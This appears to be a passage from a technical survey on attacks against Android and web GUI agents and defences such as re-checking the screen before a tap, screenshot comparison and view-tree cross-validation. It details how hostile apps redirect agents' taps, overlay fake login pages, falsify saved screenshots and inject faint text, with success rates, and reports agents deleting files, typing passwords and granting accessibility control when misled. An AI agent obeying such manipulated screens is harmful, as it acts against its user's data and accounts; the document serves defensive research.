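Descriptions of agents can be misleading about whether an agent binds its actions to elements. Qian and colleagues list AppAgent and Droidrun in their background section as agents that target components, but their later comparison of designs shows that both pick a component and then tap its centre. To find out whether an agent uses binding, a developer has to look at the final command it sends to the phone.

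The owner of a web page controls every element on it, whereas Android's sandbox keeps an app from altering another app's interface. The owning app is therefore a useful part of a node's identity, with no real equivalent among the elements of a single web page. This advantage disappears if the attacker wrote the app that the agent is operating, because the attacker is then in the same position as the owner of a hostile website.

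Overlays are harder to handle on phones. The pop-up in Jiang and colleagues' test was part of the same page as the link it covered, so an agent that read the page's structure could find both. On Android, an overlay from another app has its own window, which the agent may never read. The browser results are good evidence that binding would protect phone agents against buttons that move and apps that switch, but weaker evidence about overlays.

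### What Android offers

Android has most of the functions that the procedure needs, but several of them have limitations that a developer could easily miss.

| Purpose | Function | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the owning app | `getPackageName` | Doesn't distinguish between two windows of the same app |
| Identify the window | `getWindowId` | Content embedded from another window can carry the host window's number |
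| Read the developer's identifier | `getViewIdResourceName` | Works only if the service has set a flag |
| Recognize a node after the app has rebuilt it | `getUniqueId` | Empty unless the developer has assigned a value |
| Check that the node is visible | `isVisibleToUser` | Can wrongly be false on Android 10 and earlier when the screen is magnified |
| Update a node | `refresh` | Also succeeds if the app has reused the view for something else |
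| List the windows | `getWindows` | Returns an empty list unless the service has set a flag |
| Click on the node | `performAction` | Success means that the click happened, not that it had the intended effect |

Only an accessibility service can use `performAction` in this way. Android Developers' *AccessibilityService* states that such services should only be used to assist people with disabilities, so an agent that relies on one for general automation is using it outside its intended purpose.

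The nodes that a service receives are read-only snapshots. According to Android Developers, a node can contain outdated information because the window's content may change at any time. Calling `refresh` updates the snapshot, and returns false if the underlying view, the object that the app draws on the screen, is no longer in the tree. Android also caches nodes, and a service can clear this cache before it reads the tree again.

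To find overlays, the agent has to look beyond the current app. `getRootInActiveWindow` returns only the active window's tree, which may explain why Wu and colleagues' transparent overlay left the view tree unchanged. `getWindows` returns a list of windows, starting with the topmost. According to a comment in e Foundation's copy of the Android source code, the list contains only windows that a sighted user can interact with, so it should include any overlay that catches taps. It may omit overlays that let taps through, and these can still change what the agent sees.

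A missing setting can disable this check without any error. *AccessibilityServiceInfo.FlagRetrieveInteractiveWindows Field*, from the reference for Xamarin, a framework for writing Android apps, explains that `getWindows` returns an empty list if the service hasn't requested access to interactive windows. A badly written step 7 would then find no window above the button and let the action through. The agent should stop if the list is empty.

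Finding the target's window on the list is also not enough. If a dialog blocks everything behind it, Android normally lists only the dialog. But according to a later comment in e Foundation's copy, the window that receives typing stays on the list even when a dialog covers it. The agent therefore has to compare the order and position of the windows. Android also has a separate function for windows on other displays, which matters for an agent that works on a virtual screen.

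Agents that run on a connected computer often use UI Automator, Android's testing library, to read the screen. Android Developers' *UiObject2* describes a handle that belongs to one particular view. If the app has destroyed that view, using the handle produces an error, and Android Developers' *StaleObjectException* says the program should then search for the element again. Although the handle is bound to a view, its `click` function taps the centre of the element, so an overlay can still catch the tap. The library's `findObject` function returns only the first match, so an agent needs `findObjects`, which returns all matches, to check that there is exactly one.

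### Missing and repeated identifiers

The procedure works best when every button has its own stable identifier, but Qian and colleagues note that complex apps often strip identifiers out or use them inconsistently. App makers have little reason to maintain them for agents, since Android Developers describes reading them as mainly a feature for automated testing.

Without an identifier, the agent has to rely on an element's type, text and surroundings, which can change even when nothing is wrong. A button may go from "Send" to "Send (2)" when the user attaches another photo. A strict comparison would then stop the agent, while a loose one might accept "Send money" in place of "Send". Turning the phone can also make an app rebuild its screen, and a correct record of the element may then no longer match. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues measured how often an exact-match rule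 would interrupt ordinary tasks.

Developers can help an agent track a node across layout changes by giving the node a unique ID and assigning the same ID to its replacement. But this ID also comes from the app, so it doesn't stop a dishonest app from misleading the agent.

### List rows that change their contents

The rows of a list usually come from one template, so every Delete button in an inbox may have the same identifier, type and text. The agent can tell them apart only by recording something else from the row, such as the sender and subject. The row number isn't reliable, because a new message at the top shifts all the others down.

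When a row scrolls off the screen, Android apps also commonly reuse its view for a different item. Suppose the agent chooses John's row in a list of chats, and the app then reuses that view for Jane. The view is still in the tree, so `refresh` succeeds. If the agent takes that as proof that nothing important has changed, it opens Jane's chat and sends her the message meant for John.

To detect that John's name has gone, the agent has to compare the refreshed text with its record. Even then, the app could change the row after this check but before the click. The analogy with file handles doesn't help here, because a handle guarantees that the program is still using the same file, but not that the file's contents are unchanged.

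### Games and custom-drawn screens

If a game exposes no nodes, the agent has nothing to bind an action to. A single node covering the whole screen is more dangerous, because it passes every test in the procedure. It has the right owner, is enabled, and is unique, even if a Play button drawn inside it has changed to a Buy button.

The app's developer can solve this by reporting a node for each control. Otherwise the agent can only use coordinates, and should probably limit itself to actions that are easy to undo. It can still check that the right app is in front and that no other window covers the point it will tap. These checks would detect an app switch or an overlay, but not a change inside the game.

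### Windows outside the tree

An agent that reads only the foreground app's view tree can't find elements displayed on top of the app. Qian and colleagues observed this with notifications, which don't appear in that tree as elements the agent can use. AppAgent recognized a notification as its target, couldn't find it in the tree, and either clicked the nearest visible component or failed.

This blind spot happened to protect AppAgent from Qian and colleagues' longer attacks, which worked only if the agent tapped a notification to return to the hostile app. But it can also help an attacker. If a notification slides over a button after the agent has chosen it, the button's node still looks the same in the foreground tree. An agent that checks only that tree and then taps the button's centre will open the notification.

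## Checking the screen again just before the tap

A tap can land in the wrong app even if the agent has read the screen correctly and chosen the right button. Qian and colleagues describe one such attack, which they call action rebinding. The hostile app shows an ordinary screen, waits until the agent has captured it, and brings another app to the front while the model is still working. Screen validation can catch the switch, but how well it works depends on what the agent compares and how soon afterwards it acts.

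### How long the attacker has

Qian and colleagues measured the observation-to-action gap for five of the six Android agents they attacked, over repeated trials of three tasks.

| Agent | Average gap, from the fastest task to the slowest |
|---|---|
| AutoGLM | 4.18 to 5.18 seconds |
| mobiagent | 5.50 to 5.58 seconds |
| mobile-use | 9.90 to 11.19 seconds |
| Droidrun | 10.95 to 11.98 seconds |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 10.96 to 15.43 seconds |

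These are averages, so some individual gaps were shorter. Even four seconds is ample time to switch apps, which helps explain why attacks on single taps succeeded 100% of the time against all six agents. An attacker could also lead each agent through at least 10 of 15 harmful tasks, including sending a text message, installing an app and buying something online.

Malware scanning can't replace a check by the agent. None of the 67 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the hostile app, since it only shows harmless screens and opens other apps.

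Android limits which apps can mount this attack. According to *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries* (2026), Android 14 and later restrict background apps from opening new screens. Qian and colleagues' hostile app avoids this restriction because the agent is using it, which puts it in the foreground.

A bystander app needs more privileges. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs control of an accessibility service, which notified it when WeChat opened. The app covered WeChat with a fake login page within 50 milliseconds. On phones running Android 14 and 15, each of the five agents they tested entered the user's password on the fake page in all 20 of its trials.

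### Why retrying helps the attacker

After a redirected tap, the agent captures the screen and sees that it is in the wrong app. It usually treats this as an ordinary mishap and goes back to the app it was using, which is the hostile one. That app can then show another harmless screen, with a button in a different place, and redirect the next tap. Android keeps the app that received the first tap as the agent left it, so one tap can select files and a later one can delete them.

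In Qian and colleagues' trials, Mobile-Agent-v3, Droidrun and mobiagent returned to the hostile app every time. AutoGLM and mobile-use returned 45.7% of the time, because they tended to use the back button, which didn't always lead to that app. Restricting an agent to certain apps made the attacker's loop more reliable, because the agent treated the unexpected app as an error and returned by the most direct route.

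Confirmation dialogs can break the loop, because the agent sees the dialog and has to decide what to do about it. Qian and colleagues tested this with a dialog asking whether to delete the selected files. When the hostile app's previous screen had nothing to do with deleting files, the agents accepted in only 1 of 60 trials. When that screen said the cache was full and needed cleaning, they accepted in 34 of 60:

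| Agent | Unrelated lead-in | Matching lead-in |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AppAgent | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| mobile-use | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| mobiagent | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Droidrun | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| AutoGLM | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The paper's introduction describes this as an increase from 0% to 100%, which is true only of AutoGLM.

Checking the screen again wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because the dialog was there when the agent captured the screen and was still there when it tapped. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026) distinguishes freshness, meaning that the thing approved is still the thing acted on, from the user's authorization of the action. The deletion was fresh, but the user hadn't authorized it.

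### What a check of the foreground app would stop

Qian and colleagues didn't test a defence, so what follows is inferred from their attacks. The simplest check records which app is in front when the agent captures the screen and compares it with the app in front just before the tap. An agent with an accessibility service can identify the app from the package names in the view tree.

A stricter check compares the foreground app with a list of apps the task needs. Zhang and colleagues recommend using such a list and comparing the foreground screen before and after each action, but they tested neither.

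| Situation | Comparison with the captured app | List of apps for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Another app comes to the front during the gap | Stops the tap | Stops the tap, unless the task needs that app |
| A fake login page from another app is already there at capture | Lets it through | Stops the tap |
| The agent is deciding on a confirmation dialog in another app | Lets it through | Stops the tap, unless the task needs that app |
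| The app changes to another of its own screens | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| A notification or overlay covers the button | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| The switch happens after the check | Lets it through | Lets it through |

Either check should therefore stop nearly all the single-tap attacks if it runs after the switch. Permission dialogs are a less certain case. Two of the 15 tasks involved getting the agent to grant the hostile app a permission through a dialog, which Android's system software draws. A check that reads the topmost window should detect the dialog, but one that only identifies which app the user has open may not.

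Stopping the tap may not end the attack. Qian and colleagues found that once the hostile app had opened Android's accessibility settings, agents often carried out the remaining steps to give it control of the phone, on the reasoning that the app needed this access to work properly. An agent that stops a tap, captures the new screen and carries on could make the same mistake. The list of apps would prevent this, as long as it doesn't include the settings app.

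### Comparing two screenshots

Checking the app's name reveals nothing about a changed button inside the same app. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, by Wenpeng Xu, compares the picture instead. The tests ran on an Ubuntu desktop, where the gap averaged 6.51 seconds. Just before a click, the defence takes a new screenshot and applies three tests:

1. Cut a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point from the old and new screenshots, and convert both squares to grey. Stop if their structural similarity is below 0.92.
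2. Outside that square, count the pixels whose brightness has changed by more than 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. Stop if they make up more than 0.2% of the screen.
3. List the open windows. Stop if there is a new one whose title contains a suspicious word, such as "security", "alert" or "warning".

Structural similarity (SSIM) is a standard measure of how alike two images are:

```
              (2·μx·μy + c1) · (2·σxy + c2)
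SSIM(x, y) = ---------------------------------
             (μx² + μy² + c1) · (σx² + σy² + c2)
```

Here μx and μy are the average brightnesses of the two images, σx² and σy² are their variances, and σxy is their covariance. The small constants c1 and c2 prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. The score falls if the pattern of light and dark changes, even if the average brightness stays the same.

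Xu designed the defence to catch three types of attack. In the first, a new window appeared on top of the desktop, in one of three styles. In the second, a window that had been hidden at the time of the screenshot came up over the button. The third used an invisible layer inside a web page. These are the results with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

| Attack | Hijacked clicks without the defence | Actions stopped by the defence | Sign of the attack |
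|---|---|---|---|
| New banner in the corner | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 1.1% of pixels changed |
| New dialog in the centre | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 8.9% of pixels changed |
| New window over the whole screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Similarity of 0.632, or 69% of pixels changed |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Average similarity of 0.540 |
| Invisible layer in the page | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 | None |

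The defence stopped all 180 attacks of the first two types, but judging by the unprotected runs, only about 75 would have succeeded without it. The banner and the dialog never hijacked a click, even in those runs. The defence added less than 0.1 seconds per action, about half of it for the screenshot.

The margin between attacks and the 0.92 threshold is also smaller than Xu suggests. In individual trials across models and tasks, the similarity for the raised window ranged from 0.41 to 0.89, so the narrowest margin was 0.03. Xu's figure of 0.28 or more is based on average scores. The attacker's window was red and the button blue, and Xu did not try to match them. A closer imitation could well have passed, and Xu acknowledges that an exact copy would.

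The window test caught no attacks that the two pixel tests missed. It missed the raised window entirely, because that window was already on the list when the agent took its first screenshot. An attacker could also avoid using the suspicious words. On Android, checking which app owns each window above the target would be a better test.

The invisible layer still hijacked 44 of 45 clicks (97.8%). The pixel tests could not detect it because the two screenshots looked the same. The layer was also part of the page, not a separate window. A fully transparent overlay on Android defeats a screenshot comparison in the same way.

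### Recording changes while the model works

Jiang and colleagues' defence for web pages records changes during the whole gap, rather than comparing the page at two moments. It uses two functions built into browsers, one that reports changes to the page's elements and another that reports changes to their size.

```
1. Capture the page and start recording changes:
     - elements added or removed
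     - changed text
     - changed attributes that affect use, such as a
       link's destination or whether a button is disabled
     - changed element sizes
2. Send the capture to the model and wait for its action.
3. Just before acting, read the record.
4. If the record is empty:
     stop recording and carry out the action.
   Otherwise:
     stop recording, cancel the action and alert the user.
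```

This can detect a change that leaves the picture the same, such as a link that now leads somewhere else. It might also detect Xu's invisible layer, depending on which attributes it watches. That layer was in the page from the start, and a style change switched it on. Jiang and colleagues ignore many style changes to avoid needless stops. Neither paper tested this combination.

Jiang and colleagues added the monitor to OpenAI's sample browser agent and ran it ten times on each of the 14 cases from their comparison of browser agents. If the page misled the agent in even one run, they counted that case as a failure. The agent failed in every case without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

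Simply warning the agent in its prompt that pages can change made no measurable difference. This isn't surprising, because the model still has only the old capture to work from.

The paper doesn't report how many tasks the protected agent completed. All 14 pages were chosen or built because they change, so an agent that stops at any relevant change could have avoided every failure without finishing a task. The share price on the Yahoo Finance page updates live, so the monitor would hardly ever let the agent act there.

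A similar monitor should be possible on Android. Accessibility services receive an event when a window changes. Zhang and colleagues' hostile app used these events to detect that WeChat had opened, and an agent could listen for them too. But there appears to be no published test from 2026 of an agent that uses such a monitor, or a second screenshot, to detect app switching on a phone.

*Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the closest thing to this check in an installable Android agent. Before the agent taps a button such as Submit or Pay, a fast model looks at the screenshot and decides whether it shows every value the task requires. On a phone, this stopped an order for two copies when the user had asked for three.

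The check was designed to catch incomplete forms, and it has two weaknesses as a defence against attacks. The screen can change while the fast model is answering, and if the check itself fails, the agent taps anyway. A security check should stop the tap in that case. It would also make sense to run any check that needs a model first, and a quick comparison of the screen last.

### The time that remains

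Even a quick check leaves some time before the action. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds in their browser setup. If the agent previously took ten seconds between looking and acting, the exposed time has shrunk by a factor of

10 / 0.13 ≈ 77

If a phone agent could also get the gap down to 0.13 seconds, it would shorten the shortest average gap that Qian and colleagues measured on Android by a factor of about 32, and the longest by a factor of about 119.

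The attacker's chances don't fall by exactly this factor, however. Before, a change at almost any point in the gap would do. Now it has to come in the last 0.13 seconds, and the attacker doesn't know when those will be. Jiang and colleagues model the time until the check as equally likely to take any value between a and b seconds. If the remaining time w is shorter than that range, the attacker's best chance is

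w / (b − a)

For a model that takes 10 to 15 seconds, this is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. The attack succeeded less often in practice, twice in 1,000 trials where the page changed at a fixed time and three times in another 1,000 where it changed at a random time.

On phones, an attacker may be able to predict the time more accurately. The average gap for mobiagent was between 5.50 and 5.58 seconds on three quite different tasks. Qian and colleagues don't report how much individual gaps varied, but if they all fell within half a second, the formula would give the attacker a 26% chance. The agent could counter this by pausing for a random time before the check, since a pause after it would only give the attacker more time. A pause of up to five seconds would reduce the chance to at most 2.6%, but would add an average of 2.5 seconds to each step.

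Jiang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't tell when the check happens, which may not be true on Android. Zhang and colleagues found that four of their five agents save each screenshot in shared storage before the connected computer fetches it. A hostile app with access to that storage can see the file appear. It can also replace the image before the computer fetches it. This attack worked in 19 or 20 of 20 trials against each of the four agents.

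If the agent takes its second screenshot the same way, the hostile app can detect when the check is happening and falsify the result. The delay between saving the file and fetching it averaged about 0.21 seconds, which is longer than Jiang and colleagues' whole remaining window. The fifth agent, MobA, avoids the problem by sending the image straight to the computer.

### The cost of false aborts

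A check that stops too many harmless actions will make the agent useless, or its owner will turn it off. Xu ran 30 trials without an attack and saw no false aborts. That is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, since

(1 − 0.12)³⁰ ≈ 0.02

Even a much lower rate adds up over a long task. If each step has an independent probability p of a false abort, the probability of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 20, this is about 18%.

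| False aborts per step | 8-step tasks interrupted | 20-step tasks interrupted | Average extra attempts in a 20-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 2.2% | 16% | 36% | 0.5 |
| 12% | 64% | 92% | 2.7 |

The 2.2% comes from Xu's own data. The invisible layer didn't change the picture at all, so the trials that used it were effectively harmless for the pixel tests. The defence still stopped one action in 45 with each of three models, which the paper attributes to small rendering changes in the browser that would also occur without an attack. Three stops in 135 trials is a small number, but it is better evidence than none in 30. The trials used a simple checkout page with little movement.

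To keep 95% of 20-step tasks free of interruptions, the false-abort rate would have to be below about 0.26% per step. Showing this with the same confidence would take over 1,400 harmless trials without a stop. Xu estimates that adapting the thresholds to another desktop takes about 30 harmless trials. That may be enough to choose a threshold, but it is far too few to show that false aborts are rare.

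The last column of the table shows that the effect of a needless stop depends on what the agent does next. If it looks at the screen again, a 1% rate of needless stops per step adds only about two seconds on average to a 20-step task with ten-second gaps. If it asks the user every time, the same rate interrupts almost one task in five, and people will probably start approving requests without reading them.

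### Animations and live content

False aborts are unlikely to be independent in practice. They will cluster on screens that keep changing, where looking again doesn't help. If harmless changes arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, the probability of at least one during a gap of g seconds is

1 − e^(−λg)

If the screen changes once a minute on average, a strict check would stop about 15% of actions with a ten-second gap and 8% with a five-second gap. A faster model therefore reduces false aborts as well as the time available to an attacker. But if an advert rotates every five seconds and the agent needs ten, the check will stop every attempt.

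The thresholds from a quiet desktop would probably be too strict for a phone. On a screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels, 0.2% is 5,184 pixels, less than a third of the area of the invented Send button from earlier. A new chat message or a playing video could easily change more pixels than that.

Part of the solution is to wait until the screen has settled before the first capture. In Qian and colleagues' measurements, mobiagent captured the screen about 0.1 seconds after opening an app, while Mobile-Agent-v3 waited more than three seconds. A capture taken after 0.1 seconds may well show a half-loaded screen, which will look different by the time the agent taps. Ying and colleagues had a related problem with an early version of Coati. In one test, ten of its 32 failures occurred because it mistook apps that were still loading for blank screens and ran out of steps.

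The agent can also ignore areas that are expected to change, such as a video or the clock, but this is safe only if nothing in those areas affects the decision. The share price on a trading screen, for example, changes constantly but may be the reason for the tap. It seems best to check the target and any values the decision depended on strictly, and to allow changes elsewhere. An agent that uses element binding can also allow the button to move.

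An agent's own controls can also interfere with the check. Coati can show a small panel with a pause button on top of the app. Ying and colleagues found that while this panel was catching touches, Android marked the nodes underneath as invisible, leaving only 2 of 63. Letting touches pass through the panel during the reading brought back 62. A second check made while the panel is catching touches would therefore find almost all the nodes missing. A hostile overlay that catches taps should have the same effect, so a sudden loss of visible nodes could be a useful warning sign.

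### What to do after a stop

The right response depends on what changed. If an advert has loaded or a button has moved, the agent can capture the screen again and let the model choose again. Doing this is riskier if another app has come to the front, because the model may treat that app as part of the task. In that case, the controlling program should return to the expected app without tapping anything in the new one.

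The check also needs a limit on retries. At the 0.3% success rate from Jiang and colleagues' stress test, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. But an attempt that comes too early triggers the check, so the agent can count how many times the check has stopped it. Two unexpected app switches in one task are suspicious enough for the agent to end the task and tell the user which app appeared.

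For payments, deletions and messages, the program should probably ask the user after the first unexplained stop. It should decide this by a fixed rule based on the type of action. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the model has to recognize an action as sensitive, an attacker who manipulates the screen can make the action look routine.

### Checks after the tap

Many agents look at the screen after an action to see whether it worked, which helps catch ordinary errors. Ying and colleagues' Coati compares the screens before and after each action with the expected result, and checks the evidence again before reporting a task as finished. With these checks, the share of Coati's completion reports that were false fell from 8.0% to 5.4%. But if a redirected tap has bought something, a check afterwards can only detect the purchase.

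Some of these checks are also designed for a different kind of failure. In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent to judge whether its last action had succeeded or had changed nothing. They created the failed examples by showing the agent the same screen again, assuming that a wrong action usually leaves the screen unchanged. A redirected tap does change something, but in the wrong place. They also trained the agent to respond to a failure by correcting the action and trying again, and such retries keep a rebinding attack going.

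A better way to detect hijacked taps is to check whether the new screen makes sense as a result of the action. For example, a login page is normal after a tap on "Sign in" but suspicious after one on "View order". In *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1.85 million real transitions to predict a numerical representation of the next screen from the current screen and the action. They score each transition as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual representations, so a high score means a surprising result.

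The test used 222 login pages, each shown once after a sensible action and once, identical to the pixel, after an unrelated one. A randomly chosen hijacked transition scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one 98.7% of the time. The check takes 17 milliseconds. The model also predicts notifications, loading symbols and layout changes poorly, so a second component was trained to tell harmful unexpected changes from harmless ones. Given one of each, it ranked the harmful change higher 95.3% of the time. These figures don't give the number of false aborts at a given threshold.

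Such a check can't undo the tap, but it can stop the next action, such as typing a password into the login page. It may not help against the fake WeChat login, though, because a login page is normal after opening WeChat.

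## Comparing the view tree with the screenshot

Screen validation can't catch a forged button that was already there when the agent looked, because nothing changes before the tap. To catch it, the agent can compare the screenshot with the view tree from the same moment. The screenshot shows what the target looks like, and the view tree records its element type and which app owns it. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents cross-validate their sources, but they don't give a procedure or test one separately.

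### The steps

The procedure below is a reconstruction. It starts when the model has picked a target in the screenshot.

1. Draw a box around the target in the screenshot. Record the text inside it and the type of control it appears to be.
2. Read the nodes of every window on the screen, not only those of the foreground app.
3. Measure how well the box overlaps with each node's bounds and take the best match. If two nodes match equally well, take the one in the topmost window. If no overlap reaches a set threshold, the match has failed.
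4. Compare the node's text and type with what the picture shows.
5. Compare the node's owning app with the app that the task needs.
6. If everything agrees, hand the node over to element binding. If anything disagrees, capture both sources again and repeat the comparison once. If they still disagree, stop and ask the user.

An ordinary program should make these comparisons. A model might accept a mismatch because text on the screen offers an explanation for it.

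The usual measure for step 3 is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. If P is the box in the picture and N is the node's bounds, then

IoU(P, N) = area(P ∩ N) / area(P ∪ N)

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0. A common threshold in image recognition is 0.5.

### A real Send button and a forged one

The Send button in the invented chat app measures 144 by 120 pixels, or 17,280 pixels. That is a typical size, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a median of 17,424 pixels for the tappable graphics people touched in AndroidControl. Suppose the agent's box around the button is six pixels too far left and six too high, so it runs from 906 to 1050 across and from 2082 to 2202 down.

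```
Shared width:    1050 − 912  = 138
Shared height:   2202 − 2088 = 114
Shared area:     138 × 114   = 15,732
Combined area:   17,280 + 17,280 − 15,732 = 18,828
IoU:             15,732 / 18,828 ≈ 0.84
```

Now a hostile torch app draws its own Send button just to the left of the real one, over the end of the message field. The table compares the agent's box around each button with the nearby nodes in the view tree.

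| Node | Owning app | IoU with the box around the real button | IoU with the box around the forged button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send button | com.example.chat | 0.84 | 0 |
| Message field | com.example.chat | 0 | 0.18 |
| Forged Send button | com.example.torch | 0 | 1 |

If the model picks the forged button, the button's position, text and type all match a node perfectly, and only the node's owner shows that it is forged. An agent that reads only the chat app's tree won't find this node, because it belongs to the torch app. The best match in the chat app's tree is the message field, which scores 0.18, below the threshold, and is also the wrong type.

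A forged button placed exactly over the real one is harder to catch. The genuine Send node in the chat app's tree matches on every point, so an agent that reads only this tree will find nothing wrong. This is why step 2 covers every window.

The threshold can also reject genuine buttons, because many apps show a small icon in the middle of a larger touch area. If the paper aeroplane icon measures 60 by 60 pixels and the agent draws its box tightly around it, the IoU with the genuine Send node is 3,600 / 17,280, or about 0.21. The forged button and the message field have an IoU of 0.18, which is so close that no sensible threshold can separate the two cases. The agent must either use a detector that estimates the whole touch area or rely more on text, type and owner.

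### One agent, two ways of reading the screen

The best evidence that the view tree and the screenshot fail in different ways comes from Wu and colleagues' trials of Agent-D in its image-based and structure-based modes.

| Attack | Reading pictures | Reading structure |
|---|---|---|
| Forged elements | 5 of 10 | None |
| View-tree interference | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Display injection | 8 of 10 | None |
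| Transparent overlay | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pop-up interference | None | None |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences in the first three rows. Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.03, 0.005 and 0.0007.

In the view-tree interference attack, the hostile app's extra window took focus just as the agent read the tree or prepared to act. Android's function for reading the active window may have made the attack more effective, because once the extra window has focus, the function may return that window's nodes instead of those of the app the agent is using.

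The other agents followed the same pattern. This attack succeeded nine or ten times out of ten against those that rely on the tree and never against the two that read only the screenshot.

AppAgent reads both the screenshot and the view tree, but it still failed nine times under view-tree interference and six times each under forged elements and display injection. An agent that uses each source for a different job can have the weaknesses of both, and it gains protection only if it compares them and acts on the result.

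We can estimate what a comparison would have done for Agent-D. Let p₁ be the probability that an attack misleads the picture reading and p₂ the probability that it misleads the tree reading. Whatever the connection between the two,

P(both misled) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

P(at least one misled) ≥ max(p₁, p₂)

For forged elements, the smaller rate is zero, so in these trials the comparison would have prevented every hijacking and stopped the agent about half the time. But for view-tree interference, at least one source fails in 90% of trials, so an agent that needs both to agree would stall at least that often. A stalled task is better than a hijacked tap when the agent is making a payment, but the comparison gives a hostile app an easy way to keep the agent from working at all.

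The comparison wouldn't have helped against the transparent overlay, which succeeded every time in both modes.

### When one attacker controls both sources

Agent-D's zero for display injection in structure mode is less reassuring than it looks. Wu and colleagues displayed the misleading text in a separate window designed to leave the view tree unchanged, so an agent that read only the tree could not encounter it. But if a seller writes the same text into a product listing, the shopping app puts it both on the screen and in the tree.

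*Hijacking JARVIS* tested this situation by making the same misleading change to both the screenshot and the tree. The table gives the share of cases in which each model followed the misleading content.

| Model | Tree only | Screenshot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 53% | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16% | 22% | 23% |

All three models are now old, so the figures are probably out of date. But each was most easily misled when it had both the tree and the screenshot. *Hijacking JARVIS* suggests that the text in the tree seemed to confirm the screenshot. On clean screens, having both improved accuracy over the tree alone by 8 to 12 percentage points, so developers have a good reason to supply both despite this risk.

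In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two channels more cleanly, using web pages. Their attacker added deceptive content, such as fake forms, to a page. They then gave Google's Gemma 3 the altered screenshot, the altered tree or both, in 1,000 runs each. The agent gave away private data in 24.1% of runs with only the tree altered, 34.4% with only the screenshot altered and 35.7% with both. Pairing the altered screenshot with a correct tree therefore made almost no difference to how often the agent leaked data, although a simple program could have detected that the form was missing from the tree. In a real attack of this kind, that program would find no mismatch, because the browser builds the screenshot and the tree from the same page.

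Whether a comparison helps therefore depends on what the attacker can change:

| Attacker's action | Screenshot | Tree | Does comparing them reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a forged button beside the real one | Misleading | Correct | Yes |
| Opens a window that displaces the app's nodes | Correct | Misleading | Yes, but the agent stalls |
| Replaces the saved screenshot | Misleading | Correct | Yes, if the target looks different |
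| Covers the target with a transparent window | Correct | Correct for the app underneath | Only if the agent also checks the windows |
| Publishes a misleading product listing | Misleading | Misleading | No |
| Writes the app that the agent operates | Can be misleading | Can be misleading | No, if the two match |

The case in the last row is a realistic concern. *When Agents See Differently* covers misleading cues that a developer plants in an app's accessibility metadata or pixels before release.

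Even when the view tree and the screenshot are both accurate, they may leave out information the agent needs. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes attacks in which a link's destination is in the page's code but not in the screenshot. A defence that uses only the screenshot can't determine where the click leads. Comparing labels and positions wouldn't reveal the destination either, so the agent would have to read that as well.

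### A falsified screenshot

A hostile app can also interfere with the screenshot before it reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks on five agent frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They ran each attack 20 times per agent.

| Attack | What the hostile app needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very faint text over the screen | Overlay permission | Six models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials |
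| Text behind rounded corners or camera cutouts | Overlay permission | All five agents read it |
| Fake login page | An accessibility service | 20 of 20 against all five |
| Altered screenshot file | Storage access | 19 or 20 of 20 against four; not applicable to MobA |
| Interception of text that the agent broadcasts to a keyboard app | No permission | 20 of 20 against three; not applicable to two |
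| Interception of typed text through accessibility events | An accessibility service | 20 of 20 against all five |
| Commands run on the connected computer | Depends on how the text reaches the agent | 20 of 20 against four; not applicable to Open-AutoGLM |

For the faint text and the altered screenshots, a trial counted as a success if the model could read or recognize what the attacker had added. The test phrase was harmless, so the figures don't show how often an agent would obey a real instruction. The fake login page is stronger evidence because the agents tried to enter the password.

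Of the five agents, Zhang and colleagues list only MobA as reading the view tree as well as the screenshot, yet it also read the faint text and was fooled by the login page every time. Comparing the owning apps should have caught that page.

The altered screenshot matters most when designing a check, because a hostile app that can change the first saved image can also change the second. If both images contain the same false content, they will pass a comparison, however strict the threshold.

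The view tree can expose a faked screenshot if it reaches the agent by another route. If the fake shows a Send button where the app really has Delete, the node's text won't match the image. But UI Automator's dump command also saves the tree as a file in shared storage by default. If the agent reads the tree from there, the app that faked the screenshot may be able to alter the tree too.

The cross-check also covers only the element the agent is about to tap. If an attacker leaves the buttons unchanged and adds a sentence elsewhere in the image, the chosen button still matches its node. To catch the sentence, the agent would have to check that all the text visible in the screenshot also appears in the view tree, and many harmless screens would fail that test.

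Zhang and colleagues combined several of the attacks in one demonstration against AppAgent. Faint text made the agent wait before its next capture, which gave the hostile app more time to alter the file. The altered image then caused the agent to run a command on the connected computer. If the checks run on that computer, the attacker may be able to turn them off.

### The proposed countermeasures

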